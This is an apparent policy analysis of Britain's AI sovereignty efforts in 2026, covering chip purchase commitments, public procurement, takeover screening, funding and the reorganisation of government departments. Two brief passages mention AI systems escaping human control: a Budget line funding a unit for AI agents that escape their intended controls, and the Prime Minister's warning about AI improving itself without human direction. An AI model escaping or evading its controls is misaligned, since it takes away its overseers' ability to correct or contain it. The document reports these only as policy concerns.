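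Ministers also suggest that Britain could win 5 per cent of a trillion-dollar market for AI chips in the early 2030s, worth $50 billion, or about £38 billion. A study the government published the same day forecasts that the whole British semiconductor sector will earn £14 billion in 2030, or £17 billion if it grows quickly.

### How a promise to buy chips works

The £150 million promise is an advance market commitment, a binding agreement to buy a product that doesn't exist yet, provided it meets an agreed specification. Graphcore had wanted something similar.

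Suppose a start-up needs £50 million to finish a chip that has an even chance of working. Data-centre owners may be reluctant to be the first to use it, so investors think that, even if it works, there is only a 50 per cent chance that enough of them will buy it. If enough do, the investors' shares would be worth £180 million. The overall chance of success is one in four, so the investors can expect £45 million on average and decide not to put in £50 million.

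The government then promises to buy £40 million of the chips if they meet the specification, and to pay nothing if they don't. Half of the £40 million would be profit. Other customers will be able to watch the chips running in a national supercomputer, so the chance that they buy rises from 50 to 60 per cent. If the chip works, the investors can now expect £108 million from other customers (60 per cent of £180 million) and £20 million from the government's order. The chip still has only an even chance of working, so on average they can expect £64 million, and they invest.

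The best-known example comes from medicine. In 2009 several governments and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcal disease in poor countries, and the vaccines later reached well over 100 million children. But the two main suppliers, Pfizer and GSK, had almost finished developing their vaccines before the promise, so it probably did more to increase production than to encourage invention.

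The British scheme could have the same weakness. Under the plan, the government would award the £150 million in the summer of 2026, within a few months of announcing it. A company that could bid that quickly must already have had a fairly advanced design and the investors to pay for it. The money might help such a company grow, but would do little for one still looking for its first £50 million.

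The specification is hard to get right because the government wants chips that outperform the best existing ones, which improve every year. If officials fix the target in 2026, a start-up may meet it in 2028 with a chip that is already out of date. If the target moves with Nvidia's latest chip, the promise is worth less to the start-up's investors, because they have to bet on Nvidia's progress as well as the start-up's engineers.

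Even a chip that meets the specification may go unused if researchers have to rewrite their programs for it. Judging by Graphcore's sales, this can be a serious problem. Officials could reduce the risk by requiring the chip to run several popular open-weight models without changes.

The order might also go to a foreign company, because the competition isn't limited to British ones. However, *UK government urged to take stakes in publicly-funded tech firms* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the government changed its procurement rules to improve British companies' access to the £400 million. If a British company wins and its chip succeeds, Nvidia or SoftBank will have more reason to buy the company.

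### The state as customer

ai@cam's November 2025 study, which wanted the state to become an anchor customer, draws on a workshop that July, at which people from universities, industry, civil society and government discussed where Britain stood. They placed each part of AI on a grid according to its importance for sovereignty and Britain's strength in it. Research, talent and chip design came out as important and strong. Finance for growing companies and the ability of public institutions to act as early customers came out as important and weak.

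The researchers worry about "managed dependence" because of those two weaknesses. A start-up might train its model on a public supercomputer, fail to sell it to the NHS, and then find customers and a new owner in America. Besides public orders, the researchers propose that partnerships with foreign companies include joint development and knowledge transfer.

The study is better evidence of what informed people thought in 2025 than of what would keep companies in Britain. A workshop can identify a plausible cause, but the study did not compare companies that won public contracts with similar ones that didn't.

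The economist Sabrina Howell and her colleagues compared companies that narrowly won research contracts from the US Air Force with companies that narrowly lost them. When companies could propose their own ideas, the winners were more likely to raise venture capital and to sell to the armed forces later. Winning made no measurable difference when the Air Force specified the topic closely. A British scheme may therefore do more good if officials describe a problem and let companies find the solution.

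The Sovereign AI Unit's £180 million procurement programme is roughly of this kind. Its first two contracts, for Doubleword and Arondite, came to £5.1 million, less than 3 per cent of the budget. A second round opens on 7 December, according to *Doubleword and Arondite win first contracts under £180m Sovereign AI scheme* (Wraight, 2026). The Cabinet Office says both companies must do all their project work in Britain but can keep the intellectual property they create. Keeping it makes them more attractive to investors and to foreign buyers, who would get the inventions along with the company.

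These contracts pay for research, but large orders for the finished product are much harder to arrange. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee found that the government lacked adequate data on its digital spending and that old computer systems made it harder to connect new ones. Even if the lung cancer model won a research contract and passed its trial, its makers might have to persuade each hospital to replace software that can't connect to other systems.

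Anchor customers also have a limited effect on ownership. A large NHS contract would increase an AI company's revenue and give it a reason to keep staff in Britain, but it would also raise the price an American health company would pay to buy the company. The NHS could write conditions into the contract that would also bind a new owner, such as a right to keep using the model at the same price after a sale.

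### The watchdog's complaint

On 21 October 2026, two days after the Council's letter became public, the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee published a report calling for more public stakes in technology companies. The committee checks whether public bodies give taxpayers value for money. It accused UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which has £9.2 billion to spend on research in 2026–27, of being "far too cautious". Koopman's headline applied that criticism to the whole government.

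The committee thinks UKRI hands out grants well but should take more equity in the companies it funds. UKRI has worried that demanding equity could hold companies back. The MPs replied that the longer it and the government spent "thinking, reviewing and considering", the more opportunities they would miss. Times Higher Education's *Taxpayers ‘being short-changed’ when research commercialised* (2026) also presents the report as a complaint about value for taxpayers. Woollacott reports that the committee's chair, Sir Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, admitted it was unusual for his committee to want the government to be less cautious.

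UKRI had begun to reconsider its intellectual property terms before the report came out. The MPs had questioned its chief executive, Sir Ian Chapman, on 11 June (Public Accounts Committee transcript, 2026). In September he told an investors' conference that the terms were unusually liberal compared with those of other G7 research funders and that he was reviewing them, according to Business Quarter's *UKRI reviews spinout intellectual property terms* (2026).

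A public stake would give taxpayers a return, but wouldn't necessarily keep the company in Britain. If UKRI had owned 5 per cent of DeepMind in 2014, it would have received £20 million from Google, and DeepMind would still have become American-owned. The stake might make officials keener on a sale, since the government would share in the proceeds.

Conditions on intellectual property might do more. American universities can usually own inventions they make with federal money, but the US government keeps a right to use them. If a university gives one company the exclusive right to sell an invention in the United States, the company must generally manufacture it there too, unless officials grant a waiver. UKRI could similarly keep a licence for British public services, so that hospitals could keep using UKRI-funded research even if a foreign company bought the start-up that grew out of it.

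### Blocking sales, raising pensions and awarding labels

The National Security and Investment Act, in force since January 2022, lets ministers block takeovers or set conditions on them. A buyer must notify the government before acquiring more than 25 per cent of a company in any of 17 sensitive fields, including AI and computer hardware. ai@cam presents the Act as a useful precedent because ministers can also review smaller stakes and purchases of technology.

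Ministers have used the Act mainly against buyers with links to China. In November 2022 they ordered Nexperia, a Dutch company with a Chinese owner, to sell most of its chip factory in Newport because they considered its ownership a danger. The American company Vishay bought the factory, so it remained foreign-owned.

Ministers can lawfully use the Act only to protect national security, so they can't use it just to keep profits or jobs in the country. The Act would also do little to stop foreign investors gradually taking ownership of a company. If four American funds each bought 15 per cent, they would together own most of it, but none would reach the threshold for compulsory notification. Ministers could still choose to look at the deals.

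Wider powers to block foreign takeovers would leave British start-ups with less money to grow. Suppose an American company would pay £1 billion for a start-up and the best British offer would be £600 million. If early investors expected ministers to block the American sale, they would pay about 40 per cent less for their shares. Ministers could accept this for a company that makes software for submarines, but not for every company that uses AI.

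**Pension funds** could supply some of the money that now comes from California. Their share of British listed companies fell from about a third in 1992 to less than 2 per cent by 2022, according to the Office for National Statistics. In May 2025, 17 pension providers pledged to put at least 10 per cent of their main workplace funds into private investments by 2030, half of it in Britain. Woollacott reports that progress has been slower than ministers hoped.

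The British Business Bank is trying to attract this money. The government's July reply to MPs said it had secured the first £200 million for a fund to invest in growing British companies, and had put more than £600 million into such companies since October 2025. These sums are useful, but the £200 million would have covered less than half of Fractile's November round.

Pension managers also have a duty to their savers. A nurse whose pension fund owned part of an AI company would want the fund to sell to the highest bidder, just as the Californian investors would. British pensioners would then get the profit, which is a gain for the country even if the company leaves.

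In its November roadmap, CETaS proposed an official "Strategic AI Capability" label. A label costs almost nothing and could make other policies more consistent. If it entitled a company to computing time and faster procurement, and subjected any takeover to closer scrutiny, the government would be less likely to fund the company under one programme and then fail to keep it British under another.

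The label's usefulness would depend largely on which companies could get it. Officials should probably judge what the country would lose if the capability disappeared, and consider ownership separately. Arm is indispensable but mostly owned by SoftBank, while a British-owned chatbot company might be easy to replace. Companies would lobby hard for the label, and if 200 of them had it, it would no longer help anyone choose. Keir Starmer's objection about helping hostile states would also apply to a published list.

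One proposal would cost the Treasury nothing. Koopman reports that in October the founders of several AI companies, including ElevenLabs and Synthesia, asked for changes to employment rules that they said were holding back growth. They objected to non-compete clauses, which stop staff from joining or starting a rival for a time. California has long refused to enforce such clauses. Weaker clauses would hurt some established British companies, since their engineers could leave more easily, but more of those engineers might start companies in Britain.

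### Picking winners

Critics of this spending say governments are bad at choosing companies because officials know less about technology than professional investors and aren't risking their own money. Officials may also find it hard to stop funding a company that employs voters. In 1978 a Labour government put £50 million into Inmos, a new chip company with a design centre in Bristol. Inmos made an admired processor called the transputer but needed much more public money and struggled to make a profit. A Conservative government sold the state's stake to Thorn EMI in 1984, and five years later Thorn EMI sold Inmos to the French-Italian company SGS-Thomson.

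Supporters of public investment can point to TSMC. Taiwan's government provided nearly half of the company's capital in 1987, when private investors were reluctant, and TSMC now makes most of the world's advanced chips. But people remember TSMC because it succeeded, and neither story is much of a guide to how often such investments work.

A better reply from the Sovereign AI Unit's defenders is that private investors help choose the companies. The economists James Brander, Qianqian Du and Thomas Hellmann compared companies in 25 countries and found that those with both public and private venture capital raised more money than those with private money alone. They were also more likely to list on a stock exchange or find a buyer. But the study counted a sale as a success whatever the buyer's nationality, so although mixed funding may help companies grow, the evidence doesn't show that it keeps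 them in their home countries.

Relying on private investors to identify promising companies also has a drawback. If CapitalG and Lightspeed are eager to invest in Fractile, that confirms its promise, but it may not need the taxpayer's £10 million, which would be at most 2 per cent of the November round. Public money could be decisive for a company that no private investor wants, but officials would then have to choose it without investors' judgement to guide them. The state's money probably has the most effect on a company between these extremes, one that private investors would back if it had computing time, access to NHS data or a first customer. The government can supply these more easily than investors can.

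With an advance purchase promise, officials also don't need to guess which founder will succeed. They specify what a chip must do, and any company that can make one may compete. They can still choose the wrong specification.

A public fund will also need to tolerate failure. Suppose the Sovereign AI Unit put £10 million into each of 50 companies. If 25 failed, 20 returned the money and five returned ten times as much, the fund would turn its £500 million into £700 million. Newspapers could still report that it had wasted £250 million on companies that went bankrupt, and a minister who feared those reports might choose safer companies that needed less help.

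Inmos didn't stay British, but it built the Newport factory that Vishay now owns, and its engineers went on to start and staff other chip companies in Bristol, where Graphcore later grew and Fractile is now hiring. The public money spent on Inmos may have been well spent if the aim was to have chip designers in Bristol forty years later, though not if it was British ownership and steady profits.

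## Who decides in government, and how far the advice has been followed

An AI sovereignty plan would have to set out whether Britain mainly wants chip design jobs in places like Bristol or British owners receiving the profits. The Council asked for such a plan in a letter in July 2026. On 21 July, the new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which was best placed to write it, and divided its work among three other departments. The letter and the reorganisation came too close together to assume that one led to the other.

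### From one department to three

Rishi Sunak's government created DSIT in 2023, and Labour moved the Government Digital Service into it the next year. By summer 2026 a single Secretary of State, Liz Kendall, was responsible for AI strategy, research, data policy, the AI Security Institute and the government's digital services. Narayan was one of her junior ministers from September 2025 until 20 July 2026, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *DSIT scrapped and new AI minister appointed*.

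The government's fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*, set out the new arrangement on 22 July.

| Responsibility | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AI strategy, public sector AI adoption, AI Security Institute | DSIT | Cabinet Office |
| Science and innovation | DSIT | Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST) |
| Government Digital Service, telecoms, online safety | DSIT | Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) |
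| Screening of takeovers | Cabinet Office | BIST |
| Sovereign AI Unit | DSIT | Not stated |
| Data policy | DSIT | Not stated |

The Sovereign AI Unit seems to have moved to the Cabinet Office, which announced the unit's investments and contracts that autumn. The AI Security Institute's move was formally clear but took longer to carry out. When the institute published a letter to Burnham on 30 November, its web page footer still described it as part of DSIT.

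Kendall left the government and Narayan stayed, according to The Entrepreneurs Network's *Burnham’s First Cabinet*. Burnham promoted Narayan to Minister of State, let him attend Cabinet and had him work across the Cabinet Office and BIST. But Burnham also cut the post of Technology Secretary, as ITPro's *AI minister secures cabinet seat as DSIT merged with new business department* reported, so AI policy lost a Secretary of State who was a full member of Cabinet.

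Burnham also created an AI Taskforce, chaired by Lord Vallance, to direct and carry out the government's AI strategy. Vallance was Government Chief Scientific Adviser from 2018 to 2023. The holder of that job co-chairs the Council, so he knows its work first-hand.

According to the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026), Narayan leads the Taskforce, which reports to him and to Antonia Romeo, the Cabinet Secretary and most senior civil servant. Vallance reports directly to the Prime Minister. The Taskforce sits in the new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet alongside Louise Haigh, the First Secretary of State. A separate prime ministerial adviser on AI supports the Taskforce. If Vallance and Narayan disagreed about whether the NHS should favour British models, Vallance could take the argument to Burnham without going through the minister.

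Saran (2026) reported in *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* that peers pressed the government on AI funding and strategy the day after the abolition. On 3 August, the chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee wrote to all three departments about the changes, as the committee's *Correspondence from Chair to Cabinet Office* (2026) shows.

### Who controls the money

Narayan has a say in AI policy across government but controls little of the spending. *Ministerial Appointments* (2026) lists the ministers who control more of it: John Healey at the Treasury, Jonathan Reynolds at BIST and Yvette Cooper at the health department. BIST is responsible for science and has links to the British Business Bank. The Leeds hospital's money comes through Cooper's department.

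Healey's first Budget, on 28 October, included more than £700 million for AI. Koopman (2026), in *Budget 2026*, quotes him telling MPs that "nowhere is the necessary role for the state clearer than in AI", and promising an approach built on security and sovereignty. Security got most of the money:

- £165 million for detecting and countering biological threats
- £120 million for the AI Security Institute
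- £70 million for a centre that will use AI to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure
- £60 million for a National Cyber Shield
- £40 million for a unit to deal with AI agents that escape their intended controls
- £24 million for cyber security in hospitals, schools and councils

Those items come to £479 million, about two-thirds of the package. The Sovereign AI Fund, which invests in British companies, got an extra £60 million, about an eighth of what security got. But some of the security money also supports British companies, since £25 million of the Cyber Shield is a challenge fund for British AI and cyber security firms. The AI Security Institute is also one of the few things Britain has that foreign developers find useful.

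HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) says that backing British firms and research will make sure the country "isn't reliant on technologies developed elsewhere". That promise goes much further than the Council's, which accepts that Britain will import most of its AI, and £60 million won't be enough to fulfil it. The package's biological threats laboratory will depend partly on free use of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

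The public sector's digital budget, at £26 billion a year, could do the most to change Britain's position. It is about 35 times the size of the whole Budget package, but nobody in charge of AI controls it, and hundreds of hospitals, councils and ministries decide how to spend it.

### The map

The Council's first request was for a map of what Britain has and what it depends on. The government does not appear to have published the map or a formal reply to the Council's letter by early December, although ministers had had the letter since July.

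A slow answer doesn't necessarily mean a refusal. The Council sent its advice on chip design in July 2025, and the fullest response came eleven months later, in the AI Hardware Plan. A reply at the same pace would arrive in June 2027.

Parts of a map of suppliers and ownership exist in different places. The Government Digital Service, now part of DCMS, has a team gathering data on public bodies' suppliers, while the people writing AI strategy are in the Cabinet Office. The best figures on ownership come from an industry group, Tech Nation. The Digital Sovereignty Brief (2026), a weekly newsletter, reports its estimate that 57p of every pound from the sale or flotation of British AI businesses goes to American buyers and 9p stays in Britain. The estimate depends on a private company's method of working out how much of a firm's value comes from AI, so officials would need to check it before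 relying on it.

The government's security work may put more of the advice into practice. After a recent cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, Burnham asked for a rapid review of every department's cyber defences. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would place stricter rules on data centres and companies that manage other organisations' computers, and make them report serious attacks within 24 hours. To find weak points, reviewers will have to establish what each department runs. But they will be checking whether hackers could break in, and a system that is safe from hackers could still stop working if Washington ordered its American supplier to cut it off.

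Another possible reason no map has been published is that Burnham's ministers share Keir Starmer's worry that a public list would help hostile states. If officials have drawn up a private map, it could still guide ministers' spending, but the Leeds hospital couldn't use it to find out which suppliers share a cloud.

### The coordinator

The government has done the most in this area. The Council asked for a single official, but by the end of July a minister, a chair, an adviser and a Taskforce all had some claim to coordinate AI policy.

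On 30 November Burnham added a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) gives the committee's purpose as unlocking the opportunities of AI while managing it safely. The committee could take up the Council's plan, but the announcement doesn't include that task.

None of these documents names the person who would be accountable for an AI sovereignty plan. Narayan seems the most likely, because he leads the Taskforce and received the letter. But he shares the Taskforce with Vallance and Romeo, and neither the takeover rules nor the Government Digital Service belongs to the Cabinet Office.

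### Skills, data and trust

The Budget put money into the Council's third recommendation. The Treasury announced a centre of excellence in Manchester to develop AI talent. It also announced new chip design capability in Edinburgh, which continues the Council's 2025 recommendations on chips, and will spend £10 million a year studying how AI will change jobs. These measures fit the advice, but ministers would probably have announced most of them without it.

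The government may have gone backwards on data. DSIT opened a call for evidence on 15 July on whether ministers should take a position on the sovereignty of British data, but the department ceased to exist six days later. The call stayed open until September, though The Digital Sovereignty Brief pointed out at the time that the fact sheet didn't say who would read the answers. A company that wanted to know whether it could train a medical model on an American cloud would have had nobody obvious to ask.

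Trust in the use of health data also suffered that month. NHS England had said that hospitals using its national data platform, built by the American company Palantir, carried out 110,000 extra operations and cut discharge delays by 15 per cent. On 22 July the statistics regulator finished reviewing those claims. NHS England agreed to commission an independent evaluation from Imperial College and to add a warning to figures based on before-and-after comparisons, because other things could have caused the improvement.

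The platform may still work well. But patients asked to let a company train a model on their scans will reasonably want to know whether the NHS's earlier claims were true. The independent evaluation, if the NHS publishes it in full, could do more for public trust than a campaign telling people their data is safe.

### Trials of British models

The Council wanted ministers to try British models in public services while keeping access to the best foreign ones. The government has started the trials. The Sovereign AI Unit's December contracts with Doubleword and Arondite could make officials less dependent on one supplier. But neither contract includes a comparison of a British model with a foreign one on the same work, and that comparison was the most useful part of the Council's idea.

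The Cyber Shield may come closer to what the Council advised. Its £25 million challenge fund will support British companies, and officials are considering a regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting in which infrastructure operators and public bodies could try AI agents that defend computer networks. The Council named two fields for trials, national security and healthcare. The government does not appear to have announced anything comparable in healthcare, or to have agreed to pay for the Turing Institute's open-source model.

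Ministers have worked harder on access. In September Burnham said in his first speech to the United Nations that Britain was building an AI defence partnership with the United States (Stan, 2026, *'Rise to this moment'*). That partnership would not automatically cover civilian models such as the one that writes the Leeds hospital's letters. In the same speech he called for global AI rules, which Donald Trump rejects. The White House's decision in October to let the AI Security Institute test new models again was a more concrete gain, and the £120 million in the Budget should help keep the institute worth sharing models with.

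### The October speech and the November letters

Narayan gave a speech on safety, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), at Imperial College London on 12 October, a week before the Council's letter came out. He touched on sovereignty when discussing dangers that cross borders, saying that increasingly capable models, distributed openly, "make it impossible to be an isolated island". The hospital would use these same models as a fallback if its American supplier withdrew, so a government that persuaded other countries to restrict them would weaken British fallbacks.

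He said Britain would rely on its own scientific expertise, technical capabilities and institutions to understand powerful AI. This is a limited kind of sovereignty, since it means being able to judge foreign models but not replace them. Twelve days later, in the Treasury's announcement, he was more direct: "We cannot afford to rely entirely on technology built overseas."

On 30 November Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs that questions the Prime Minister, and sent it a two-page letter, published as *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI* (Burnham, 2026). The Prime Minister's Office's account of his appearance doesn't mention sovereignty. He warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, and called for an international agreement to keep people in control. He came closest to the Council's subject when he said that AI's future "must be shaped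 by elected governments serving the public", which could equally mean the British or the American government.

Burnham had asked the AI Security Institute to publish its own letter, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), dated 29 November. His office describes it as a briefing on the growing risks. He also offered the institute's expertise to other countries, which could make Britain more useful to the middle powers it might want to work with.

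In March, Hersey judged that sovereignty had overtaken safety as the government's main concern. By the end of November, safety seemed to be the main concern again. Ministers have good reasons to worry about safety, but the same few people now have to divide their attention between it and the Council's plan.

### An official, a committee or every department for itself

The argument for a single accountable official is that nobody else sees everything the government is doing on AI. According to the Bennett School's summary of Cambridge research, for example, lessons from industrial strategy don't reach procurement. A single official would notice if the government gave a British company free computing time in the same month that 30 hospitals signed five-year contracts with its American rival. MPs would also know whom to question.

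But an official can't tell the Health Secretary how to spend the NHS's money. The Vaccine Taskforce of 2020, the government's own model for the AI Taskforce, had much more than a coordinator. Its first chair, the investor Kate Bingham, reported directly to the Prime Minister, and a small panel of ministers could approve its spending quickly. It could also buy several vaccines before anyone knew which would work. Its test of success was simply whether enough effective doses arrived. An AI coordinator would need a similar test, such as the number of essential services that had switched to a second supplier in the past year without harm.

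In its November roadmap, CETaS proposed a **Cabinet sub-committee** led by the AI minister. The ministers who hold the budgets would take part, and its decisions would bind the whole government. If it decided that no hospital could depend on one AI supplier for essential work, Cooper would have to carry that out even if she had argued against it.

Under the CETaS plan, however, Narayan would chair a meeting of people who outrank him. Burnham avoided that problem twelve days later by making himself chair of the new committee, but a Prime Minister has less time than an AI minister. Ministers who meet once a month could also agree a rule for AI contracts but couldn't check whether 200 hospitals were following it. The committee was created in a week of warnings about runaway AI, so it may spend most of its meetings on that subject.

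The third possibility is to leave **responsibility with the departments**. The July fact sheet defends a similar approach, saying that technology and innovation "are not separate sectors of our economy". Staff at the Leeds hospital know better than the Cabinet Office what happens on a ward when discharge letters are late, and the Ministry of Defence knows which systems must work without an internet connection. Central control has also disappointed before. In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, an article for the Institute for Government think tank, Dunlop points out that the Government Digital Service struggled to modernise other departments when it was in the Cabinet Office.

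Separate departments can each make a sensible decision and together produce a bad result. On 16 July an American investment firm agreed to buy Gooch & Housego, a British maker of optical parts for aerospace and defence, for £345.6 million, subject to clearance under the National Security and Investment Act. The company works in photonics, one of the fields the Council thinks Britain might lead. Five days later, responsibility for screening takeovers moved to BIST, whose other duties include attracting investment. If officials there looked only at the danger to defence supplies, they could reasonably approve the sale while the Council was advising ministers on how to lead the world in the same technology.

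Dunlop would have kept DSIT and given it more backing. She argues that it could consider AI together with other technologies and the government's digital plans, which three departments with wider briefs will find harder. She also puts the cost of a reorganisation at up to hundreds of millions of pounds, including lost productivity. But she admits that DSIT struggled at first to influence the rest of government, so its record is only modest evidence for putting everything in one department. Since Burnham is unlikely to reverse the change, her more useful advice is for him to demand clearer responsibilities.

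The three arrangements can work together. The Cabinet committee could set the rule on second suppliers, departments could apply it to the services they know, and a named official could publish which services had failed. Burnham already has the committee and the departments. HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) says he and Healey will set out their vision in a 10 Year Plan and the next spending review. Those would be natural occasions to name the official and provide the money.
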